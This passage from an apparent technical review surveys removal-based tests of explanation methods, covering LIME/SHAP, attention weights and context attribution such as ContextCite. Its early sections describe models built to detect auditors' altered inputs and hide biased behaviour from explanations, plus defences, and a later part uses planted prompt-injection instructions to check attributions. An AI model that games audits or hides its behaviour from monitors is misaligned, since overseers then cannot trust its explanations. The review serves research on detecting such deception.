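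This detected every deceptive model in tests on the same three datasets, with no false alarms, but only with a suitable threshold. For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 worked. For LIME, it had to lie between 0.11, the highest reading for a model without the deception, and 0.12, the lowest for a deceptive one. Both readings varied by about 0.01 between runs, so an auditor who had to choose the threshold in advance could easily get it wrong.

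LIME's margin is narrow partly because its altered inputs are less realistic than SHAP's, so even a model not built to deceive behaves oddly on some of them. The method detects that a model behaves differently on real and altered inputs, whatever the cause, and can't establish whether it was built to deceive. The tests also used simple rule-based models, so they don't show how often the method would wrongly flag a more complicated one.

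The repair usually restored the sensitive feature to the top of the explanation. It partly failed on one Communities and Crime model explained with LIME, where that feature gained importance in second place but not in first. The auditor could still detect that this model was deceptive.

Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the auditor can obtain realistic cases, which may be expensive, although the method worked almost as well on COMPAS with a tenth of the data. The auditor must also be able to query the model many times without arousing suspicion. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a model that deceives only occasionally, which they expect to be harder to detect.

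### More realistic samples

A model can treat the explainer's inputs differently only if it can distinguish them from real data. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) replaced LIME's random noise with rows from a GAN designed for tabular data and filtered out the least realistic ones. The table shows how often LIME ranked the sensitive feature first when explaining a deceptive model. In the last column, the model's owner also had access to the generator.

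| Dataset | Ordinary LIME | LIME with generated rows | Generated rows, owner has the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| German Credit | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

The defence nearly solves the problem on COMPAS but comes close to failing on Communities and Crime. Even when the owner had the generator, though, the sensitive feature was among the top ten of that dataset's 100 features in over 80% of explanations, so an auditor who read that far down the list would usually find it.

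Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, tried three other generators with similar results. Two of them made LIME much harder to fool on COMPAS and German Credit but not on Communities and Crime. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that the generators miss strict relationships in the data. Some columns in that dataset are shares of one population and must add up to 1, so a generated row whose shares don't is easy to recognise.

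The third generator, a variational autoencoder, made LIME easier to fool, perhaps because of poorly chosen settings. SHAP improved less than LIME because it still combines generated values with original ones, which can produce rows whose values don't fit together. IME, an older way of estimating Shapley values, was hard to fool even without a generator.

This defence assumes that the auditor has a good generator, and training one takes data similar to the model's training data. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. They add that inspectors don't need every explanation to be right, because a few that expose the bias would be enough to flag the model. But realistic sampling also moves an explanation towards conditional removal, so it might attribute a prediction to race when the model uses only a column correlated with race.

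### Combining LIME and SHAP

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, because the two methods fail differently as a deceptive model gets better at recognising altered inputs. SHAP's accuracy declines gradually once the model's F1 score for recognising them reaches about 0.5, while LIME stays accurate until about 0.75 and then fails abruptly. On COMPAS, the combined method's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME's.

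The method therefore improves mostly in how it fails, and it still fails against a model that recognises altered inputs well. Multiplication also has a drawback, because if a deceptive model drives either score for race close to zero, the product is close to zero too. Chauhan and colleagues justify the multiplication by saying that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative, and two negative scores would give a positive product.

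They tested only models designed to deceive either LIME or SHAP alone, and acknowledged that a fair comparison would need a model designed to deceive the combination. They also left open whether the combined scores explain ordinary models as well as LIME or SHAP does.

### Deliberate gaming and ordinary models

All these experiments use models built to behave differently on altered inputs. They show that an uninformative explanation can get a good score, but not how often this happens. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which concerns the explanations language models write for their own answers, makes this kind of claim precise. It calls a metric gameable at a given score if at least one model can reach that score even though what its explanations mention is statistically unrelated to what affects its predictions. In one of its examples, a model that repeats the whole input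 as its explanation gets a perfect score on a test of whether explanations mention an influential inserted word, but this doesn't show how typical models explain themselves.

Deliberate gaming matters most when whoever controls the model also benefits from a good score, such as a lender under audit or a research team competing on a benchmark. Masked training doesn't prevent it, because a developer can modify the model afterwards. A separate evaluator such as EVAL-X doesn't reliably prevent it either, as Hsia and colleagues showed with their word-count explanations.

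An ordinary model hasn't been trained to recognise a deletion test, but it may still react to missing features. The unmodified models in Hsia and colleagues' experiment give some indication of how strongly. Removing a random 10% of the words lowered their confidence by 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the dataset, and that drop includes any effect of lost information. Scattered gaps on this scale therefore had little effect on BERT, and can't explain most of LIME's score of 0.38 on Movies. This result doesn't cover tests that remove most of a text, or removals that leave a misleading sentence behind.

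## Erasure tests in the dispute over attention weights

In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether attention weights can serve as attributions, and much of their evidence came from erasing things.

In the text classifiers that Jain and Wallace (2019) studied in *Attention is not Explanation*, an encoder turns each word i into a vector hᵢ, its state. An attention layer gives each state a weight αᵢ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the final layer classifies the weighted average Σ αᵢhᵢ. A heatmap of the weights therefore looks like a ranking of the words by importance. Jain and Wallace note that the claim that attention weights show importance was common, and that one of them had made it himself.

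The encoder complicates this interpretation. It was usually a recurrent network that read the text in both directions, so the state at one word could hold information about any other. A large weight on the state at "great" therefore does not necessarily mean that the model gave the word itself a large weight.

### Three interventions

Researchers tested attention in three ways that are easy to confuse:

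- **Removing a word from the text.** The network recomputes every state and every weight. The change in output shows how much the prediction depends on the word, whichever states carried its information.
- **Setting one weight to zero** and scaling up the others so that they again add up to 1. The states stay as they were. The change shows how much the final layer depended on that one state.
- **Replacing all the weights**, for example by shuffling them. The states again stay the same, and the change shows how much the output depends on that particular pattern of weights.

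Suppose two models classify the text "great film", and only "great" provides any evidence. Both models give "great" an attention weight of 0.9 and "film" a weight of 0.1. One model's encoder keeps the words separate, so the final layer would score their two states 4 and 0. The other model's encoder spreads the evidence across both states, so each would score 3.6.

| Encoder | Original score | "great" removed from the text | Weight on "great" set to zero | Weights swapped |
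|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps words separate | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Spreads the evidence | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Both models depend entirely on "great", but changing the weights reveals this only in the first. If the final layer is linear and would give state i a score of ℓᵢ on its own, the text's score is L = Σ αᵢℓᵢ. Setting weight i to zero then lowers the score by

αᵢ(ℓᵢ − L) / (1 − αᵢ)

Even a large weight has no effect if the state's score equals the average. When each state depends only on its own word, as in the first model, removing a word has the same effect as zeroing its weight, because the remaining weights keep their proportions.

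### Attention compared with leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace removed one word at a time (leave-one-out) and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They computed Kendall's τ between these changes and the attention weights, and did the same with gradients. The table gives averages for some of their datasets, with a range where results differed between classes.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, words kept separate |
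|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.33–0.34 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| Newsgroup messages | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records (anaemia) | 0.42–0.44 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

Attention correlated only weakly with either measure when the encoder was recurrent. With a simple encoder that processed each word separately, attention's correlation with leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher on average.

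The out-of-distribution objection barely weakens this result. IMDB film reviews, another of their datasets, average 179 tokens, and removing one token hardly makes a review unusual. Noise is a bigger concern, because most words in a long text barely affect the output, but Kendall's τ still includes their ranking. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that leave-one-out and gradients, which face the same noise, agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, except on SNLI. Leave-one-out also misses redundant evidence, and Jain and Wallace don't treat it as the correct answer.

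### Other weights with the same output

Next, Jain and Wallace kept the states fixed and changed the weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had a very large weight. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights were high on "waste" and the adversarial ones on "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. For patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few decisive words identify these patients.

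Shuffled weights are out-of-distribution because they give states weights that the attention layer would not have assigned. But the negative verdict rests on outputs that stayed the same after shuffling, and the unusual weights could explain this only if they cancelled a real effect in text after text. The shuffling result therefore holds up fairly well, though it shows only that the final layer did not depend on that pattern of weights. The model may still have depended on the word, as the "great film" example illustrates.

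The adversarial search is weaker evidence. For an average IMDB review, it can adjust 179 weights to match effectively one output number, so it will often succeed. Jain and Wallace concede that the resulting weights might be unlikely under the attention layer.

### Erasing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied an easier test to attention weights. They asked whether the weights correctly rank the states that the attention layer receives, rather than the original words. Their classifiers predicted the topics of Yahoo Answers questions or the ratings attached to reviews. Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero and left the text unchanged, although a later paper, *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), describes the experiment as removing tokens.

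The erasure tests began with single weights in recurrent models whose final attention layer weighs whole sentences. For 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, erasing neither the largest weight nor a random one changed the predicted class. This may be partly because the texts are redundant. In a question about sport, for example, several sentences can each reveal the topic.

They then erased weights one at a time until the predicted class changed, in four different orders: at random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. A good order should need few erasures. Attention often did better than random but worse than the gradient. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6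 to 1. In ten of these sixteen models, the gradient order needed fewer in more than half of all texts. The product often did slightly better than the gradient alone.

The gradient has an advantage in erasure tests similar to occlusion's advantage in deletion tests. In a two-class model with a linear final layer, the gradient order ranks states by ℓᵢ and the product ranks them by αᵢℓᵢ, which is close to the formula for the effect of an erasure. Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't show which class a state supports. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", where "great", "too" and "bad" have the largest weights. Erasing these states removes evidence for both classes, which can delay a flip even if all three mattered. Serrano and Smith acknowledge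 that attention might identify states that influence any class, not just the predicted one.

They scaled up the remaining weights because the average would otherwise shrink towards zero, which never happened in training. Scaling keeps the average within the range of the text's own states, where a linear final layer can't respond erratically. The late stages of the test are less reliable because the average then consists of states that had tiny weights during training, so fitting their scores would have done little to reduce the training loss. Many decisions in the recurrent models flipped that late, which weakens the evidence about how many states a decision needs. This matters less for the comparison between attention and gradients, since both erasure orders end up among these low-weight states.

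Models without an encoder avoid the out-of-distribution problem, because erasing a weight then amounts to giving the model a shorter text. Their decisions flipped after far fewer erasures, and ranking the weights by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. The results are therefore least unfavorable to attention where erasure produces the most ordinary model states. However, removing the encoder also stops words from sharing information, and Serrano and Smith think this is the more likely explanation for the difference.

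### What counts as a fair alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but reject the argument from adversarial weights. The attention layer was trained with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace bypassed it and chose new weights separately for each text. For Wiegreffe and Pinter, a fair alternative is a complete model that produces different weights through its own attention layer. They also argue that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

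Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. Giving every hidden state the same attention weight and retraining lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news topic task. They excluded the two news datasets from further tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

They then trained adversarial models to match the original predictions while using different attention, with the loss

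difference in predictions − λ · difference in attention

where λ sets how much the attention should move. These models exist. On IMDB, one had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. For most datasets, though, moving the attention further cost more accuracy in matching the predictions than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

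Another test used the attention weights to guide a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
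| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the adversarial ones on every task except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute that exception to the unbalanced data, and they conclude that attention learns something meaningful about which words matter.

Training the adversary solves the distribution problem, because its final layer was trained together with its attention weights. However, as with masked training, the result describes a new model. It shows that two networks can make the same predictions with different attention, but not how much the original network depends on its weights. The guide test has a similar limit. It shows that the weights pick out informative words, but this reflects the data as much as the model that produced the weights.

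### Tasks where attention is the only route

Vashishth and colleagues argue that the negative findings depend on the task. They replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones, either in both training and testing or only in testing. Only the second version gives the network weights it never trained with, so comparing the two bears directly on the out-of-distribution objection. They report accuracy in percent for every task except translation, which uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

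| Task | Learned weights | Change, equal weights in training and testing | Change, equal weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

On reviews, nearly all of the 6-point fall disappears when the network trains with equal weights, so most of it comes from using weights the network did not train with rather than from the task needing attention. On CNN questions and translation, a large loss remains even after the network trains with equal weights, and the loss is much larger without that training.

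The SNLI result follows from how the model is built, so it is weaker evidence for attention than it appears. The final layer receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's states, and the second sentence affects that average only through the weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes the second sentence's influence completely, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about chance for three classes. The experiment shows that attention carries necessary information in this model, but not that the words with the largest weights were responsible for the answer.

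Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention doesn't reflect the model's reasoning on single texts because it acts only as a gate, letting more or less of each state through. But a gate that shuts out a state does determine whether the final layer can use it. Their measurements support the claim better than the comparison to a gate does. With shuffled weights, 84% of predictions on a sample of film reviews were still correct, compared with 24% on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions.

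They also shuffled the attention weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, and performance fell substantially even on single texts. They did this only at test time and in several layers at once, so internal states unlike those in training probably account for some of the fall.

### Rollout, value zeroing and relevance propagation

A transformer repeats attention in every layer. Each token collects information from the others and adds it to what it already holds, so after a few layers a position may contain very little of its original token. Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traces the weights back to the input. It averages each layer's matrix of attention weights W with the identity matrix I, to represent what each token keeps of itself, and multiplies the layers together:

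rollout = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁, where A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Suppose a position in layer 2 draws equally on two positions in layer 1, and a given input token makes up 40% of the first and 80% of the second. Rollout gives the token a score of 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.6. A variant, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from each token.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one token at a time with an unknown-word token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, nearly as high as rollout. Rollout and flow improved only slightly on raw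 attention in DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that the evaluation compared rollout and flow only with raw attention. Rollout also uses only attention weights, so it gives the same map for every class. The paper's method adds gradients and relevance scores to make the map specific to a class.

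Attention weights also don't reflect the size of the value vectors they multiply, and a large weight on a very small vector adds almost nothing to a transformer's output. Value zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other tokens' representations change. The weights stay the same, so other tokens don't gain influence as they would if the weights were rescaled. However, the weighted sum shrinks, which Serrano and Smith rescaled their weights to prevent. The paper reports better results than earlier methods in three kinds of evaluation, all on text encoders.

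Researchers have also adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form that multiplies the input by a gradient with modified rules for attention and normalisation layers, which takes one backward pass. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), where the features are genes, attention-aware propagation clearly outperformed rollout in a perturbation test, scoring 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140 on the three reported measures against 0.017, −0.002 and 0.885. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where relevance propagation still disagrees with the results of removing inputs.

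### What remains in dispute

Researchers now widely accept that a raw attention map is not a reliable ranking of input tokens. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models use words they have been told to avoid, calls attention weights a "routing" signal that doesn't directly indicate what information a model uses. The share of attention on the forbidden word was nearly the same when the model failed (0.011) as when it succeeded (0.012).

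Researchers agree less about whether a faithful explanation has to be the only one possible. Jain and Wallace think a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accept an explanation that is one of many. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

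Anyone running an erasure test on a transformer must also decide whether to let attention change when a token is removed. Zhang and McMillan found that on a vision transformer, masks optimised for the insertion test shifted attention away from its pattern on the original photograph. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, therefore propose two versions of their test, one that recomputes attention on the altered text and one that keeps the original weights. Recomputing shows how the model responds to the new text, including any shift of attention to other tokens. Keeping the weights isolates what the token contributed to the original prediction, but it combines attention from one text with content from another, which the model never does in normal use.

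## Removing context from language models

Many chatbots answer questions using documents that a search system has added to the prompt. Context attribution scores each part of such a prompt (a document, sentence or token) by how much it contributed to the response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies text that caused the response, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence about a merger and gives the wrong year, that sentence caused the answer but doesn't support it. Removal tests apply to contributive attribution.

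### How ContextCite works

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, but a language model can word the same answer in countless ways. ContextCite therefore keeps the response that the model gave to the full prompt and measures how probable that response remains when parts of the context are missing:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random list v of zeros and ones, one for each source, with equal probability. Delete the sources marked zero.
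3. Give the model the shortened context, the question and the original response R, and multiply together the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of R. Call the result f(v).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 32 times, and convert each f(v) to a logit.
5. Fit a linear model, b + Σ wᵢvᵢ, to the logits with the lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero. The coefficient wᵢ is the score of source i.

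This is close to LIME with sentences as features, except that it doesn't give extra weight to lightly altered copies. It can work with few model runs because most statements depend on few sentences. The number needed grows roughly with k · log(d), where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total number of sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the context's 98 sentences accounted for most of the effect. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words instead, the linear model predicted the effects of removing them less accurately, perhaps because a statement depends on more words than sentences.

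A single response may also be unusual for the model. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which likewise holds the response fixed, therefore prompts the model 500 times and uses the most frequent response.

When ContextCite attributes one statement in a longer response, it keeps everything the model wrote before that statement, which can hide a source. Suppose the response is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the context sentence that gives his birth year hardly affects the second statement, because the first statement still contains the year.

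### The top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the response after removing the k highest-scoring sources:

top-k drop = log p(R | full context) − log p(R | context without the top k)

The top-k log-probability drop is a deletion test that stops after k removals. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) resembles faithfulness correlation. To compute it, the tester removes random sets of sources, adds up the scores of the sources that remain each time, and takes the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities of the response.

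Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on two small language models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. ContextCite, using 32 random removals, matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and average attention weights. Attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares ContextCite with three other methods. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation, TracLLM searches long contexts using similar scores, and *TokenShapley* (2025) computes Shapley-style scores for single tokens. The table gives results for questions about Wikipedia articles.

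| Method | Llama 3 8B: top-1 drop | Top-5 drop | LDS | Qwen3 8B: top-1 drop | Top-5 drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.2 | 126.6 | 0.97 | 61.7 | 120.0 | 0.96 |
| AttriBoT | 38.9 | 51.6 | 0.88 | 99.8 | 146.4 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 17.3 | 51.8 | 0.64 | 50.2 | 147.3 | 0.76 |
| TokenShapley | 11.2 | 47.3 | 0.39 | 49.8 | 140.3 | 0.56 |

The drops are large because the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens. A drop of 64 on a response of 100 tokens averages only 0.64 per token, so drops are hard to compare between models that write responses of different lengths.

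On Qwen3 8B, ContextCite has the highest LDS and the lowest top-5 drop. Here too, a method scores better when it removes context the way the test does, as Trinh and colleagues point out. The LDS uses random removals, as ContextCite does, and exact leave-one-out would get the highest possible top-1 drop. ContextCite's lead over AttriBoT on Llama 3 8B therefore suggests that AttriBoT approximated leave-one-out poorly there, or that the two methods ran under different conditions.

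Prompt injection offers a partial check on whether attributions are correct. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, and if the response follows it, the instruction should get the highest attribution score. ContextCite ranked the instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of attacks written by an optimisation algorithm, but those sets had only about 20 examples each.

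At least one of the apparent errors may have been a correct attribution. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a man who had set himself on fire in protest, not to the planted text. The model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite was probably right.

### Two passages that state the same fact

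A planted instruction usually appears once, but retrieved documents often repeat each other. Suppose passages A and B state the same fact, and the log-probability of the response falls by 5 only if both are removed.

Removing either passage alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. With random removals, B is missing half the time, and removing A in those cases causes a drop of 5. The average effect of removing A is therefore 2.5, as it is for B. The top-1 drop is 0 whichever passage ranks first, and the top-2 drop is 5.

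The scores of 2.5 give the best linear fit, but removing one or both passages never changes the log-probability by 2.5. The fitted model overestimates the log-probability by 1.25 when both passages are present or both are missing, and underestimates it by 1.25 when one is missing.

Now add a passage C whose removal always lowers the log-probability by 1.

| How the scores are computed | A | B | C | Top-1 drop | Top-2 drop |
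|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over random removals | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Leave-one-out does better on the top-1 drop, even though it missed the most important fact in the context, while random removals do better on the top-2 drop. A tester who reports only one value of k could therefore find either method better, depending on the value.

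More copies make the problem worse for random removals too. With m copies of the fact, each gets a score of 5/2ᵐ⁻¹, which is 0.31 for five copies. On average, one random subset in 32 omits all five copies, so a run with 32 removals has a 36% chance of never removing the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest checking it on a few extra random removals, but these would also rarely remove all five copies.

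Exact leave-one-out also takes a lot of compute, because it needs one model run for every source, and the longest article in the ContextCite experiments had 872 sentences. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out values at once. A better approximation doesn't help with redundancy, since the exact values for A and B are zero.

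### When a shortened prompt is still an ordinary prompt

Removing a whole retrieved document avoids much of the out-of-distribution objection. Search systems return varying numbers of documents, so a prompt with four documents is as ordinary as one with five.

Removing a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. The remaining text is fluent, so a detector of unusual inputs would probably accept it, but its last sentence is now a false claim about John. A change in the model's response could come from that claim as well as from the missing information about Charlie.

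Deleting tokens inside a sentence often leaves text that no one would write. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measures this on film-review sentences with Gemma-2b, a small autoregressive (left-to-right) model. It counts an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigns it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the range over three attribution methods used to choose which tokens to change.

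| What happens to the chosen tokens | Instruction-tuned Gemma | Gemma fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Replaced with an unknown-word token | 97.3–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 93.3–98.5% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Attention to them set to zero | 62.6–80.9% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Rewritten by a second language model (Pythia-1.4B) | 1.4–1.7% | 0.7–1.3% |

For the instruction-tuned model, every ordinary removal method produced many unusual inputs. With erasure, the share of unusual inputs also depended heavily on which attribution method chose the tokens, so erasure would not affect all attribution methods equally in a comparison.

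Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to corrupted text. But fine-tuning a model to output labels may also make it worse at judging how probable a sentence is. If so, the low figures in the last column would partly reflect this reduced ability.

### Rewriting words to change the answer

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose replacing the top-ranked tokens with a counterfactual, a fluent rewrite that changes the model's prediction. They train a second language model, the editor, on sentences with 5% to 50% of their tokens masked, together with each sentence's label. The test then has four steps:

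1. Mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution ranks highest.
2. Give the editor the masked sentence and the label that the tested model considered second most likely.
3. Run the tested model on the editor's rewrite.
4. If the prediction hasn't changed, mask another 10% and try again, stopping at 50%.

The score is the average percentage of tokens masked, and lower is better. On the fine-tuned Gemma, with Pythia-1.4B as the editor and 200 film-review sentences, the size of the gradient scored 33.5%, erasing single tokens 35.5% and gradient × input 40.5%. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored 44.1% and Integrated Gradients 45.7%, about the same as random importance scores (44.6%). Integrated Gradients used only five steps along the path from the baseline, which may be too few to be accurate. On news topics, all the methods scored between 42.0% and 44.0%, and random importance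 scores got 44.0%.

These rewrites are much more natural than sentences with missing words, but the test no longer measures the effect of removing words. An editor asked to make "This is a good film" negative could change "a" to "no", and the prediction might flip even though "a" contributed nothing. A low score shows that new words in those positions can reverse the prediction. The score partly reflects what the model relied on, but replacing "good" with "bad" both removes evidence and adds opposing evidence, and the score combines the two effects.

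### Removing the same amount for every method

Another way to soften the test is to remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. In one metric by Zhao and Shan, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding (the vector that represents it) 80% of the time and otherwise gets a vector of zeros. A second metric reverses the probabilities, so higher-scoring tokens are more likely to be zeroed. Both measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change, relative to the change from zeroing the whole input.

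Huang and Chan found that this rewards methods for giving high scores in general. On long film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 tokens, while a version of value zeroing kept 8. Random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency, compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients and 0.032 for value zeroing.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average to a target π. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04. For a target of 0.45, α is ½, because the square roots 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 average 0.45. Every method then keeps the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

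After this correction, random scores came last for sufficiency on both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The results for comprehensiveness were less convincing. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own attribution method, had the best average on both models, but on one model its lead came entirely from a score of 2.398 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Its average over the other four datasets was 0.55, below raw attention and value zeroing (both 0.57). On the other model, random scores had the best comprehensiveness of all nine methods on short film-review sentences.

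A score above 1 means that zeroing some of the tokens changed the output more than zeroing all of them. That can happen on a yes-or-no question if the model gives nearly the same answer to an empty input as to the full passage, because the score's denominator is then very small. Huang and Chan acknowledge that text with zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text, even when every method removes the same amount.

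### What the model already knew

Even when removing a passage leaves an ordinary prompt, a low score for that passage is ambiguous. The passage may be irrelevant, another passage may contain the same information, or the model may have learned that information in training. For example, if a prompt contains an article that names Paris as the capital of France, removing the article hardly changes the probability of "Paris".

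Running the model without any context helps distinguish these cases. In the two-passage example, the log-probability falls by 5 when both passages are removed, which shows that the leave-one-out scores were zero because the passages are redundant. If the response stays just as probable without any context, the model either learned the answer in training or can predict it from the question.

Trinh and colleagues controlled what three models knew by fine-tuning them on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They gave each model 1,987 questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning. The attribution rankings changed considerably after fine-tuning. The rankings before and after scored only 0.34 to 0.56 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top ranks.

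They count this as a fault, arguing that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That is reasonable for corroborative attribution, but under contributive attribution the ranking should change, because a model that has learned a fact can answer without the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same behaviour as unintuitive for users but consistent with what their scores mean.

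Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to label each passage as already learned or new. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. This is clear evidence that removal scores don't show where a passage came from, but weaker evidence about how the model used the passage. A model can use a passage in its context even if it was also trained on it, and it may have encountered facts from the "new" passages before the fine-tuning.

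The same study measures accuracy as well as probability, so that a change of wording, such as "Paris" in place of "The capital is Paris", does not count as a change in the answer. On Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages alone produced the same accuracy gain as the full set of six, but removing them lost only 44% of that gain. The other three passages could therefore supply more than half of the gain, so redundancy is common in this dataset.

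The methods ranked differently on the accuracy tests than on the top-k drop and the LDS. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that probability tests are insufficient. However, they ran the accuracy tests on the cybersecurity questions and the probability tests on other datasets, so the data could also explain the difference.

The ambiguity matters in practice when developers use removal as a training signal. *SelfCite* (2025) trains models to cite their sources and bases the reward on what happens when parts of the context are removed. A correct citation for a well-known fact could then earn little reward.

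### Reasoning models and long contexts

Running dozens of removals for every response is slow. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, run them only on a set of training examples and use the results to learn which attention heads to trust. (A head is one of the many parallel attention calculations in each layer of a transformer.) The method, AT2, scores a source s as

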